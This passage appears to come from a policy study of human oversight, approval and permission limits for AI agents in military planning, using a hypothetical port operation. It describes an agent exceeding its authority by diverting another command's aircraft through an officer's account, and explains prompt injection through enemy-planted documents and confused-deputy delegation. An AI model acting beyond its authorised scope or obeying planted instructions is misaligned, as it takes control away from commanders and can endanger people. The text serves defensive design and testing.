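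The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to be more specific in its own draft, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. A tester could check all of these requirements, but they only cover what the equipment makes possible. A headquarters could buy equipment that meets every requirement and give it to an officer who approves everything. Senator Ruben Gallego was worried instead that existing safeguards might be weakened. In his June letter to Hegseth (Gallego, 2026), he asked for mitigation measures in case the new edition compresses testing or curtails human judgment over the use of force.

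### Judgment, control, loops and approval

People use five terms for the human role, often interchangeably. But the terms have different meanings, and a tester would look for something different depending on which one was used.

| Term | Meaning | What a tester would look for in the port case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgment | A person forms a reasoned view of whether and how to act | The commander can explain why the third course of action is better than the second |
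| Meaningful human control | A person understands a system well enough, and has enough influence over it, to determine its effects | The staff can predict how the agents will respond to a changed order, and can redirect them |
| Human in the loop | The process waits until a person acts | No drone flight goes ahead until an officer approves it |
| Human on the loop | The process continues unless a person intervenes | Flights go ahead after five minutes unless an officer stops them |
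| Formal approval | An authorised person records consent | The log has a name, a time and a version number |

These are working definitions because none of the terms has a settled meaning. Just Security calls "meaningful human control" as ambiguous as the Pentagon's phrase, and Outlook India notes that the "loop" terms are not agreed legal categories. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja, 2025) compares seven sets of principles. International texts use other terms where the American text uses "responsible". UN experts on autonomous weapons wrote of human-machine interaction, the Political Declaration refers to "context-informed judgments", and the states at a 2024 summit referred to "appropriate human involvement". An officer who types a prompt has interacted with a machine and is involved, but may not have made any judgment.

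An officer who approves whatever appears is in the loop but exercises no judgment. A commander who sets limits on targets, places and times the day before has exercised judgment, even if nobody is in the loop when a weapon fires. An essay in War on the Rocks objects to "loop" language because it implies continuous oversight that even conventional weapons don't have. The essay prefers to emphasise the judgment of the people who authorise force before a weapon is deployed. If that is right, much of the judgment takes place during planning, which is probably the best reason to care about planning tools, whether or not they count as weapons.

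Whether a person is in or on the loop can also depend on a system's settings. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out an entire mission by itself, and the company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, which Just Security cites, the operator must make the final decision to engage. A unit could presumably change that rule without buying a different drone, and a headquarters could change a similar rule in a planning workflow.

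In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which it has not published. Bloomberg saw the text, and NDTV carries its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A chapter on the future envisions moving from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department keeps a human in the loop "for critical operational decisions". This can be consistent with the chapter, since the official was describing current practice. But "critical" is open to interpretation, and choosing which forty reports go into a summary may not look like a critical decision at the time.

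### "An officer approved it"

The official's answer is a common one. When critics worry about AI in planning, its defenders point to the person who approves the result. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. An authorised officer approved the output.
2. The officer knew what the output contained and how reliable the system was at producing it.
3. The officer assessed it against something other than the system's own account.
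4. The officer would have rejected it if it had failed that assessment.

If all four are true, it is reasonable to conclude that human judgment determined the outcome. But an ordinary approval log records only the first.

Suppose the strike agent in the port case produces a ranked list of twelve sites to attack, including the missile battery, its radars and its fuel stores. An officer opens the list at 02:10 and approves it at 02:14, an average of 20 seconds for each site.

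The second premise is true only if the officer understands the system accurately, and general figures don't provide that understanding. A commentary in War on the Rocks cites HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models made up answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. That range is too wide to guide anyone, and answering a quiz question from memory is a different task from summarising a report in the prompt. The same commentary cites a more relevant comparison from the 18th Airborne Corps, in which Maven identified 60 per cent of objects correctly in 2024, against 84 per cent for human analysts. An officer with that figure would know to recheck every image, but the figure is two years old, and the software may have improved a great deal.

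An operator's understanding of an agent also goes out of date. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that an agent with memory becomes a different system to test from one week to the next, even if nobody has announced a change. They conclude that delegation between agents, opacity and adaptation all weaken the operator's understanding and leave less time to intervene.

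The third premise requires information from outside the system, because the twelve sites, the reasons for their ranking and the summary behind them all come from the same workflow. The officer can find a false reference by opening the cited reports, but this won't reveal a relevant report that the orchestrator never retrieved. To find what is missing, somebody has to search the document store separately, ask an analyst who knows the coast, or look at a map from another source.

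The officer also needs the authority to reject a plan and a realistic alternative to it. A captain on the night shift may be allowed to correct a unit's name but not to send back a plan that a general is waiting for. And if the staff has let the agents do all the planning, an officer who rejects their plan at hour 60 has nothing to replace it with.

Procedures can also make refusal harder than approval. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo from Hegseth on defence against drones, which requires a signed explanation for every rejected request and sends each one to a joint task force. The memo does not cover the review of AI plans, and there are good reasons for its rule when drones are attacking a base. But if a headquarters adopted the same rule for AI plans, a tired officer would have one more reason to approve them.

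None of this proves that the officer at 02:14 failed to exercise judgment. Someone who has studied that coast for two days may recognise all twelve sites and quickly see that the list is sound, but the log would look the same if the officer had read nothing.

A little arithmetic helps to separate the two. Let f be the share of outputs that are flawed, d the share of flawed outputs that the officer rejects, and r the share of sound outputs that the officer also rejects. Then the share of approved outputs that are flawed is

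f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)(1 − r)].

Suppose one output in ten is flawed. If the officer approves everything, one approved output in ten is also flawed, so approval gives the commander no new information. If the officer rejects 80 per cent of the flawed outputs and 5 per cent of the sound ones, only about 2.3 per cent of approved outputs are flawed. If the officer rejects a fifth of all outputs at random, the review looks fairly strict, but 10 per cent of approved outputs are still flawed. Approval is informative only if the officer is less likely to approve flawed outputs than sound ones, which a headquarters can measure.

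An approval also applies to a particular situation. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a particular tank formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. It is doubtful whether the original decision still covers a search for the individual tanks. Plans have the same problem. If the missile battery moves at hour 20, the commander's choice at hour 5 was a judgment about a coast that no longer exists in that form. (Whether an agent may act on the change without asking again is a question about its authorisation boundary.)

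### Experiments on machine advice

Reviewers can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it leaves out. They can also show the opposite, algorithm aversion, and reject machine advice that is better than their own judgment.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in 2024, reports the largest experiment in a security setting. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made an initial identification, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The researchers varied how competent the adviser was said to be and measured how much participants already knew about AI.

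People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and how the adviser's competence was described also affected how people responded to advice.

The participants were members of the public, and each aircraft had a correct label, so the numbers should not be applied to officers reviewing plans. The pattern is still a warning for a department that opened GenAI.mil to its whole workforce before providing formal training. A short introductory course could move people from mild suspicion to too much trust. It would be better to train reviewers on the system's actual mistakes until they can find them.

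Language models may make the problem worse because their explanations are so fluent. The War on the Rocks commentary on Maven warns that officers will tend to defer to fluent recommendations with precise coordinates. This prediction is plausible, but there is little evidence on how officers respond. A comparison of teams with and without agents, like the one at the Army's Command and General Staff College, can show which team produced the better analysis. To learn whether the people with agents would notice a bad analysis, the experimenters would have to deliberately put mistakes in front of them.

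Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified supervisability, meaning whether people can effectively supervise a system, as one of four things that agents put under strain. They did not assess it because the practices they had collected did not include the necessary experiments on people. They also argue that nobody can judge whether an operator relies too much on a system without first knowing how well the system performs. They name supervisability as a priority for research. Until someone does that research, a headquarters will have to measure how well its own reviewers supervise these systems.

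### How many reviewers would a day's targets need?

The Iran campaign of 2026 suggests the scale of the task. According to the commentary in War on the Rocks, US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The figure is unofficial, and "generate and prioritize" could mean anything from proposing new targets to sorting a list that analysts had already made, so the number is best treated as an order of magnitude. The commentary also attributes a figure of 5,000 targets in a single day to Project Maven and a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour to intelligence officials. The commentary's total of 13,000 strikes over 38 days agrees with Stanley's testimony to Congress.

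Suppose one person spends ten minutes on each target, checking the date of the image, opening the main sources and looking at what is next to the target. The number of reviewers needed on duty at any moment is then the number of targets per day times ten, divided by the 1,440 minutes in a day.

| Rate | Person-hours a day | Reviewers on duty | People needed, with eight-hour shifts | Time per target if one person decided them all |
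| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 342 a day (average over the campaign) | 57 | 3 | 9 | 4 minutes 13 seconds |
| 1,000 a day | 167 | 7 | 21 | 86 seconds |
| 5,000 a day | 833 | 35 | 105 | 17 seconds |
| 1,000 an hour | 4,000 | 167 | 501 | 3.6 seconds |

These are minimums. They hold only if targets arrive evenly, reviewers take no breaks and nobody checks the same target twice. If reviewers work for only 45 minutes in each hour, seven posts become ten. A second opinion on every target doubles the total.

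Maven has more than 50,000 users, so the Pentagon could probably assign 21 reviewers, or even 105, if it chose to. Finding the 500 needed for 1,000 decisions an hour would be a serious burden. Reviewers would have to read imagery, estimate harm to civilians and recognise legal problems, and there may not be many people with those skills to spare in wartime.

Each reviewer's workload matters as well as the number of reviewers. A reviewer who takes ten minutes per target sees 48 in an eight-hour shift, and the forty-eighth may not get the same attention as the third. Dividing the list also means that nobody sees all of it. One reviewer may approve a strike on a bridge and another a strike on the road that civilians would use instead, and each decision may be reasonable on its own. A headquarters therefore needs someone to review the strikes together, and the table does not include the time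 this takes.

The last column is the relevant one for claims about the commander. No general can personally judge 1,000 targets in a day, which would leave 86 seconds for each even without sleep. Commanders have always delegated, and there is nothing wrong with that. But the judgment is then made by the reviewers, so they need the time, the independent information and the power to refuse.

### Requirements that a headquarters could check

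The table turns the conditions for judgment into requirements for the twelve-site list. The numbers are illustrative, as they were for the halt test.

| Requirement | Acceptance criterion | How someone could get round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reviewer spends at least ten minutes on each site | The log contains no faster approval, outside emergencies that the commander has defined | Leave the page open and do something else |
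| The reviewer ranks the sites before seeing the agent's ranking | Every list has an earlier human ranking with a time stamp | Enter a careless ranking |
| The reviewer approves, changes or rejects each site and gives a reason | No site lacks an entry, and 200 approvals in a row lead to an inquiry | Reject a few sites at random |
| Reviewers find errors that testers have planted | They find at least 54 of 60, and reject no more than 5 per cent of sound sites | Learn to recognise the testers' style |
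| The staff can manage without the agents' product | In an exercise, the staff rejects the whole product and still delivers a usable plan on time | Prepare the alternative beforehand |

Minimum review time is the easiest of these to automate and the weakest on its own. It prevents the four-minute approval but doesn't ensure that the reviewer is reading. Setting the right minimum also requires timing reviewers who do find errors. A ten-minute minimum would waste time if good reviewers need six minutes, and would be too short to ensure a proper review if they need twenty.

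Asking for a human ranking first uses the same idea as the Horowitz and Kahn experiment. The staff can then see how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the machine's answer. If the staff later learns which sites were correct, it can also tell whether those changes were improvements.

The number of recorded rejections is hard to interpret on its own. Two hundred approvals in a row may mean that the reviewer has stopped checking or that the agent is very good, so the response listed in the table is an inquiry rather than a penalty. A quota for rejections would be a mistake, since reviewers would meet it by rejecting sound sites.

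Planted errors come closest to testing the fourth premise directly, because they show what a reviewer does when the output is wrong. Airports use a similar method, with software that inserts images of fake weapons into luggage X-rays. For the port list, testers could move a radar to last month's position, cite a report that doesn't support the claim, or remove a hospital from the description of a site's surroundings. Some planted errors should be omissions, such as leaving out a report that the battery has moved, because reviewers who check only the references in front of them will miss these.

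If a team must catch 54 of 60 planted errors to pass, a team with a true detection rate of 80 per cent would pass about 3 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 95 per cent would pass about 97 per cent of the time. The test also needs its limit on rejecting sound sites, because without it a team could catch every planted error by rejecting every site. The result applies only to the kinds of error the testers thought of, so they should add each real mistake from operations to the test.

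The testers must also make sure that no planted error can become a real order. The safest way is to plant errors only in exercises and in copies of past tasks. Reviewers will know they are in an exercise and may concentrate harder than usual, so the measured rate at which they catch errors is probably too high. Planting errors in live work would give a better estimate. But for a target list, the risk that reviewers miss a planted error and it is acted on is too great, even with software that blocks marked items. For a supply plan, where a person will load the ship a day later anyway, a headquarters might reasonably accept that risk.

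### When delay costs lives

Slow review can also get people killed. A mobile launcher that fires and moves within fifteen minutes may be gone by the time a ten-minute review ends, and then it can fire at the port again. The new targeting doctrine states more generally that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Hegseth's counter-drone memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. This is plainly right when a drone is two minutes away.

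The existing directive makes allowances for speed, so review time does not have to be the same in every situation. It exempts from senior review certain weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles, including against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for normal procedures. These weapons may select only equipment, not people, as targets, and an operator must supervise them.

The port plan doesn't belong in the urgent group. Reviewing twelve sites at ten minutes each takes two of the 96 hours available, or about 2 per cent, and less if two officers divide the list. Reviewing 1,000 targets takes 167 person-hours, but with enough reviewers on duty, each target waits about ten minutes.

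The harm from a ten-minute delay for review depends on the target. Suppose reviewers check a hundred proposed sites, five of which are wrong, and catch four of the five. The review prevents four mistaken strikes, but it also delays the 95 sound ones and wrongly stops a few of them. If the sites are fuel depots and bridges, the delay does almost no harm. If they are launchers about to fire, the delay may lead to more deaths than the four mistaken strikes would have caused.

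Mistakes can also be deadly. NDTV reported that the Pentagon was investigating a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. The report does not connect the strike to AI, but a reviewer needs a few minutes to check for things like a school next to a target.

A sensible rule would therefore let the commander define emergencies in advance, such as incoming fire or a launcher preparing to shoot, and set a shorter review for them. Officers would record each time they used the shorter review. If half of all approvals in a month are recorded as emergencies, either the fighting has become much faster or the staff is using the shorter review to avoid the ten-minute one. Someone should then check a sample of those approvals to find out which.

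## What an agent may do without asking

A commander can't personally send every message or book every flight, so staff officers act under delegated authority. They use some of the commander's power within limits the commander sets, and the commander remains responsible for what they do. Nobody can delegate power they don't have, so the commander reinforcing the port can let a captain schedule the headquarters' own drones but can't let anyone give orders to a neighbouring command's aircraft.

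An agent that acts for a staff needs limits of the same kind. Its authorisation boundary is the line between what it may do alone and what needs a person's approval. In the port case, this line has been easy to draw so far because the agents only searched, calculated and drafted. Suppose the headquarters now gives the intelligence-collection agent a tool for submitting requests to a scheduling system that several commands share, to save its collection officer some typing.

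At hour 8, cloud spoils the satellite pass that should have shown whether the missile battery had moved. The agent has been instructed to find out by hour 12. It searches the shared schedule and finds a surveillance aircraft that the neighbouring command is flying over a shipping lane. It submits a request marked "immediate" through a tool that uses the collection officer's account. The neighbouring command's software automatically accepts immediate requests from that account, because until last week a person had typed every one of them. The aircraft turns towards the port, and nobody watches the shipping lane for three hours.

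### Instructions, capability and authority

An agent's task, access and authority can differ, though people often treat them as the same thing and they may coincide in routine work. The staff told the agent to find the battery by hour 12. Its tools let it submit any request that the collection officer's account could submit, while the commander had authorised it only to propose flights by the headquarters' own drones. The request followed the staff's instructions and the tool worked properly, but the agent could do much more than anyone had authorised.

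In several cases in 2026, AI laboratories' own agents acted outside their authorised scope. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) traces one group of these cases to capability that was "simply broader than its intended authority".

The quickest fix would be to add a line to the prompt, such as "never task another command's aircraft". That makes the model less likely to write such a request, but can't rule it out. The line's effect also depends on the rest of the prompt, including an urgent deadline, forty reports and perhaps a document that seems to describe an exception. The model may also fail to identify whose aircraft it is.

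A permission takes effect after the model has written its request. The program around the model, or the scheduling system itself, checks whether the agent's credentials cover the action and refuses if they don't, regardless of how the model interpreted its instructions. At an October event covered in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*, Felipe Fernandez, chief technology officer of Fortinet Federal, said, "You can't expect the model to protect itself." He recommended putting controls outside the model, in a gateway that monitors what goes in and out and can cut off access. His company sells security products, but the argument applies no matter who supplies the gateway.

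Written limits are still useful because they take almost no effort to write, and the staff can use them to express preferences that permissions can't, such as choosing sensors that won't alert the battery's crew. But the staff should assume that the agent will sometimes fail to follow them.

### Sorting actions by consequence

At two tool calls a second, the rate assumed earlier for the halt test, the port agents would make 7,200 calls an hour, more than any staff could approve. Officials at the October event disagreed about how much approval is realistic. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a human "has always to be in the loop", while Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies have enough people to involve someone at every step. A staff can partly meet both concerns by reserving approval for the actions that matter.

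| Kind of action | Port example | What can go wrong | Sensible default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | Search for reports on the quay | The agent shows users material they may not see, or a search on an outside website reveals the staff's interest | Alone, within listed sources |
| Drafting | Write a flight schedule in a draft folder | Very little until somebody uses it | Alone |
| Sending | Email the schedule to air planners | People act on it before anyone can correct it | Alone within the immediate team, otherwise with approval |
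| Tasking other units | Book a drone flight | People and aircraft move, and something else goes uncovered | Approval by someone with authority over the unit |
| Changing records | Mark a tanker as available | Other staffs and agents rely on a false entry | Approval, unless the software can fully undo the change |

The kind of action sets only a default for whether an agent must ask first. Correcting the spelling of a unit's name and removing a hospital from the list of protected sites both change a record, but their consequences are very different. The collection agent's "request" for an aircraft sounded like a message, but it had the effect of an order because the other command's software accepted it automatically. A staff should therefore classify an action by what will happen next if no person steps in.

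### Small steps that add up

Suppose the headquarters lets the agent move a drone flight by up to 30 minutes without asking. The rule is reasonable, but the agent could delay the same flight by 30 minutes eight times without breaking it. The drone would then arrive four hours late, and nobody would have watched the coast at dawn.

If a rule limits each step to an amount c, then n steps can add up to n × c. The staff also needs a limit B on the total over a stated period:

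x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ B,

where each x is the size of one change. If B is 60 minutes a day, the gateway blocks the third half-hour move.

If the software refuses a four-hour change and accepts a half-hour one, the agent may just repeat what worked, without trying to evade anything. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards, wrote in its August 2026 post *Back to the Future* that agents with broad instructions can "unpredictably seek, probe, and execute multiple paths to achieve their goals".

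Cumulative effects are harder to control when several agents use the same resource. Suppose the supply agent delays a transport aircraft by an hour, the collection agent extends a drone flight that needs the same runway, and the strike agent reserves the airfield's fuel. Each stays within its own limits, but together they leave no slot for a medical flight. Someone therefore has to identify the runway as a shared resource beforehand and set the limit for the runway rather than for each agent.

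Information can also become more sensitive when it is combined, and adding up the sensitivity of each piece doesn't measure the total. A fuel order, a tide table and a request for a weather forecast may each be harmless, but together they could reveal when the ships will arrive. In its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), NIST asks the public how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether its user may see the result.

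Asking an officer to approve each step doesn't solve the problem, because the eighth half-hour change looks just like the first. Too many requests also cause what NIST calls consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" to keep the work moving. The post mentions approved "flight plans" as one remedy. In the port case, the collection officer would approve three drone flights over a named stretch of coast between set hours, and the gateway would refuse anything else. If the battery moves, the agent has to submit a new plan, which takes time but brings the change to someone's attention.

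### Instructions hidden in documents

The officer's request, the staff's rules and the text of the forty reports reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. Developers mark the parts and train models to give some of them priority, but this only makes the right behaviour more likely. A sentence in a report that reads like an instruction can therefore influence the model as an instruction would. Security specialists call it prompt injection when someone plants such a sentence on purpose.

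The risk is modest for a logistics staff that reads only its own side's documents. But intelligence staffs deliberately read what the enemy has written, such as intercepted messages and captured files, along with social media posts and public shipping notices that anyone could have planted. An opponent who expects software to read a document can include text meant for the software. An analyst viewing the page may not be able to see that text.

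When an agent reads material the enemy can write, the enemy can in effect write part of its prompt. Before giving an agent access to such material, the staff should ask what it could do if the enemy were giving it orders. An agent that can only draft might do harm by producing a misleading draft, but one that can also task aircraft might send a drone away from an enemy battery just before it fires.

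Summarising the documents first doesn't reliably remove the danger. The orchestrator sends its two-page summary to the other three agents, so if it copies or paraphrases an instruction, that instruction can reach the collection agent, which never opened the original report. A stronger design separates reading from acting. One agent reads the untrusted documents and has no other tools. It fills in a form with fixed fields, such as map coordinates, time and type of vehicle. Ordinary software checks each field before passing it on, so a field that accepts only coordinates can't carry an order to divert a drone.

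The form also leaves out much of what makes a report useful, including its author's doubts, and it can contain false coordinates. The design protects the staff against hidden orders, but intelligence officers still have to deal with enemy deception, as they did before agents.

### Candidate requirements and their limits

Under **least privilege**, an agent gets only the access it needs for its task, and only for as long as it needs it. GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* describes guidance in which government cyber agencies say that privileges "directly determine the level of risk" agents can introduce. The agencies also warn of scope creep, in which an agent ends up with more access than its function requires. The collection agent had this problem as soon as it received an officer's account. Rojas said at the October event that he would not want to give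 an agent his own privileges or roles.

It is hard to know beforehand what access an agent will need. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* explains that an agent's behaviour may change as it gathers information, which complicates least privilege. If the staff grants too little access, the agent stops or keeps asking for more, and consent fatigue returns. Tight permissions can also fail. NIST warns that an agent may gain more access by exploiting a vulnerability or using a forgotten credential it finds.

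**Every agent has its own identifier and credentials**, which the system links to the person or system operating it. The neighbouring command's software would then have received a request labelled as coming from an agent working for the collection officer, and could have held it for a person to read. Investigators would also have had an accurate log, whereas the actual log listed the officer as the sender.

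Identity shows who is asking, but not whether the request is a good one. Delegation also complicates identity. If the supply agent may not book flights, it might ask the collection agent to book one. Security engineers call the collection agent a "confused deputy", because it uses its own permissions for an agent that lacks them. To prevent this, the system has to pass the original requester's limits along with the request, and each handover may tighten those limits but not loosen them. An orchestrator that starts new agents during a run also needs a way to issue identities within seconds and cancel them afterwards.

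Before a consequential tool call runs, the gateway holds the agent's request while ordinary software tests it against written rules. For a flight request, the software could check that the headquarters owns the aircraft, that the day's total stays within the limit, and that an officer has approved this exact aircraft, time and area. If the agent changes the aircraft, time or area after approval, the approval no longer counts. Richard and colleagues include such executable runtime constraints among the narrower claims that testers could still support for agentic systems if the methods mature. They also point out that agents may select tools, and developers may add new agents, after certification. The rules therefore belong in the same gateway that the watch officer closes to halt the agents.

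The check depends on accurate data. If the ownership table is out of date, the software will consistently approve the wrong aircraft. The check also can't do much with free text. An agent that can't submit a flight request might still email a pilot, and no simple rule will recognise every wording of "please come and look at the port". A person has to make judgments such as whether a diversion is worth the gap it leaves.

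A **probabilistic contract** is a technical specification, not a purchasing agreement. It states the conditions under which it applies, a rule, and how often the agent will comply. A contract for the port might specify that, with this model and these tools, at least 99.9 per cent of runs will produce no summary that overstates how certain a source was. Such contracts suit agents whose behaviour varies between runs, and they can cover qualities that a gateway can't check at the moment of the call.

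A 99.9 per cent compliance rate means much more if it applies to each run than to each tool call. If it applies to each call, a run has 200 calls and failures are independent, the probability that the whole run complies is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82, so nearly one run in five would break the rule. Even at 99.9 per cent per run, a headquarters with 400 runs a day should expect a violation every two or three days. That may be tolerable if the violation is a badly worded summary, but not if it diverts an aircraft.

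An enemy who plants documents will also look for inputs unlike those in the test, for which the stated probability may not hold. A headquarters can use such contracts for drafting, but for tasking and record changes it needs a gateway that refuses. (What tests can establish about either is a separate question.)

### What NIST and the Pentagon require

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 and asked for comments on agent security and on the identity concept paper, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The concept paper drew more than 600 responses. The main result so far is the ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which Booth (2026) and three co-authors published on 27 October.

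NIST's tenets call for every agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. An agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, people should become involved when the stakes rise, and the agent should not be able to alter the log of its actions. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient". The tenets are good, but they don't specify how high the stakes must be before people become involved, or who those people should be. NIST also acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and it plans a practice guide.

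ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* reports that the project leaves out systems that only retrieve documents and answer from them. This gap matters for intelligence work because the project would cover the collection agent but not a tool that only summarises captured documents, even though hidden instructions could distort that tool's summaries too.

In a second project, NIST is selecting controls from SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, to fit particular kinds of AI system. It calls these selections overlays. Of the five it proposes, one covers single agents and another covers several agents working together. By early December 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offered a draft outline only for predictive AI, the older kind of system. For now, none of this work obliges the port headquarters to do anything.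 The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's agent initiatives are not binding regulations, though its frameworks often influence procurement standards.

The second version of the Pentagon's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) lists controls to consider for AI systems in use, including least privilege, refusing network connections by default, identifying the services that connect to a system, and validating input. All of these would help in the port case, although input validation works better on a date than on free text such as a captured letter. But the controls are offered as guidance, and "it is up to stakeholders to select which ones to apply". The guide doesn't mention AI agents.

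It does restate some firm rules from other policies. A system must have formal authorisation before it begins operations. If it interacts with systems outside its "authorization boundary", the organisations must have an agreement "detailing the system interaction and authorities". DoD uses "authorization boundary" for the edge of the system that an official has approved, not the limits on what an agent may do, so an agent could stay inside the boundary and still take actions nobody has authorised. The agreement is still the natural place for two commands to settle whether one command's agent may request the other's aircraft, and whether a person must accept the request.

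A newer instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, gives the guide more force in proprietary software development. For this work, Pentagon organisations may use only AI services that follow the guide's cybersecurity requirements and have explicit authorisation, MeriTalk reported. People must also review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. This limits what an agent may do without approval according to the consequences, but it covers only writing code. The instruction would require human approval if an agent rewrote a safety-critical part of the flight-scheduling software, but it has no such rule for an agent that uses the software to divert an aircraft.

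### A permission table for the collection agent

The headquarters could write the missing rule itself. The table covers the collection agent during the 96-hour operation, and its numbers are illustrative. The gateway blocks any action not listed.

| Action | Who decides | What the software enforces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the summary, drone schedule and satellite timetable | Agent alone | Read-only access that expires at hour 96 |
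| Draft a collection plan | Agent alone | The agent can save only to the draft folder |
| Send a draft to the port staff | Agent alone | A fixed list of recipients |
| Book one of the headquarters' own drones | Collection officer | The approval matches the aircraft, time and area |
| Move an approved drone flight | Agent alone up to 60 minutes a day in total, then the collection officer | A running total for each drone, across all agents |
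| Request another command's aircraft | Collection officer, who sends the request personally | The agent has no credentials for the shared request system |
| Mark a request "immediate" | Collection officer | The agent can't edit the priority field |
| Change ownership or availability records | Nobody, through this agent | No write access |
| Ask another agent to do any of these | As if the collection agent did it itself | The gateway applies the limits of both agents |

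At hour 8 the agent would still have detected the cloud and found the surveillance aircraft. It could then have sent a request to the collection officer. The officer would have seen whose aircraft it was and could have telephoned the neighbouring command to ask what the aircraft was watching. The two commands might well have agreed to divert the aircraft.

This takes a few minutes, or longer if the collection officer is asleep, so the duty roster should name a deputy. If the neighbouring command often has aircraft to spare, it could set aside four flying hours a day for the port staff. The agent could then book those hours without asking, because the command that owns the aircraft would have already delegated that authority.

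The table doesn't stop the officer from forwarding a bad request without reading it. It also doesn't apply to the neighbouring command, whose software will still accept any immediate request from the officer's account, including one from someone who has stolen the password. Only that command can change this, by requiring one of its own officers to approve every diversion.

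## What a test of an agent can show

Permissions can stop an agent from booking the wrong aircraft, but they can't show whether its plans are any good. To find that out, a headquarters has to run the agents and grade the results. Suppose the port staff runs its whole workflow 300 times on past and invented crises, experienced planners grade every plan, and none of them finds a serious error. The fielding authority then has to decide whether those 300 runs are a good reason to rely on the next one in a live crisis.

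### Claims, evidence and argument

Engineers set out the reasoning for such a decision in an assurance case. It consists of claims about a system, evidence for them, and an argument that the evidence supports the claims in real use. For the supply agent, it might begin like this:

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The staff could carry out at least 95 per cent of the agent's load plans with the ships and aircraft it has. |
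| Evidence | Transport officers' grades for 300 load plans, with the agent's trajectory for each |
| Argument | The test used the same model, tools and instructions as the real workflow, databases with the usual gaps and errors, and ports like those the headquarters may have to reinforce. |

The argument is the easiest part to skip. For a fuel pump it is almost trivial, because the pump on the test bench is the same as the pump on the ship. For agents it is the weakest part, according to an August 2026 study of agents in military command and control by Richard and colleagues. They conclude that a programme can make clear claims, gather plenty of evidence and satisfy every step of the official process, yet still have little reason to expect the tested behaviour in the field.

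### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

The researchers extracted 240 test practices from 26 public documents, mostly from military organisations, on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems. They counted a practice only if the document described it in enough detail to identify what testers examine, at which stage, and against what criterion. They then worked out what each practice assumes about the system, which gave them eight assumptions in total. They argue that agents weaken all eight.

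One assumption behind testing is that testers can put bounds on a system's behaviour. Nobody can try every input, so testers divide inputs into groups that the system should treat alike and try one or two from each. This works for a transport calculator, which should handle 41 tonnes much as it handles 42, but it works badly for an agent that builds its own actions from goals and tools. In Richard and colleagues' example, a system proposes two transfers. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both are unit reassignments, so a tester who tries only one may well pick the harmless one.

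An ordinary test also fixes the system's input. But the orchestrator in the port case searches the document store itself, so some of its input depends on its searches. Suppose testers add a storm to the scenario and the plans get worse. The storm may have made the problem harder, or it may have led the orchestrator to retrieve weather reports instead of the report on the damaged quay. The testers should log the searches, but they still can't attribute the difference to the storm alone.

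Agents can also acquire new connections in service. Testers approve a system together with a list of the databases, tools and other systems it works with. The study describes an ally connecting its national system to a coalition's planning agents. Engineers may see this as routine integration, but it makes the approved list out of date and brings in another country's rules of engagement and secrecy rules.

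Statistics on repeated trials assume that each trial is a separate draw from a process that stays the same. A language model's output varies from run to run, and in an agent an early difference affects every later step. A tester therefore learns little about the system from a single plan it produced.

Engineers also like to test each component separately, then test only how the components interact. This is efficient when a written specification fixes what the components pass to each other, but agents pass each other text that one model generates and another interprets. When the strike agent is tested alone, it gets a clean summary from the testers instead of whatever the orchestrator would write in the workflow.

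Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, and less than 3 per cent of the time by using either one alone. A planning staff isn't trying to attack its own system, so these percentages don't apply to it, but the experiment shows that models that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

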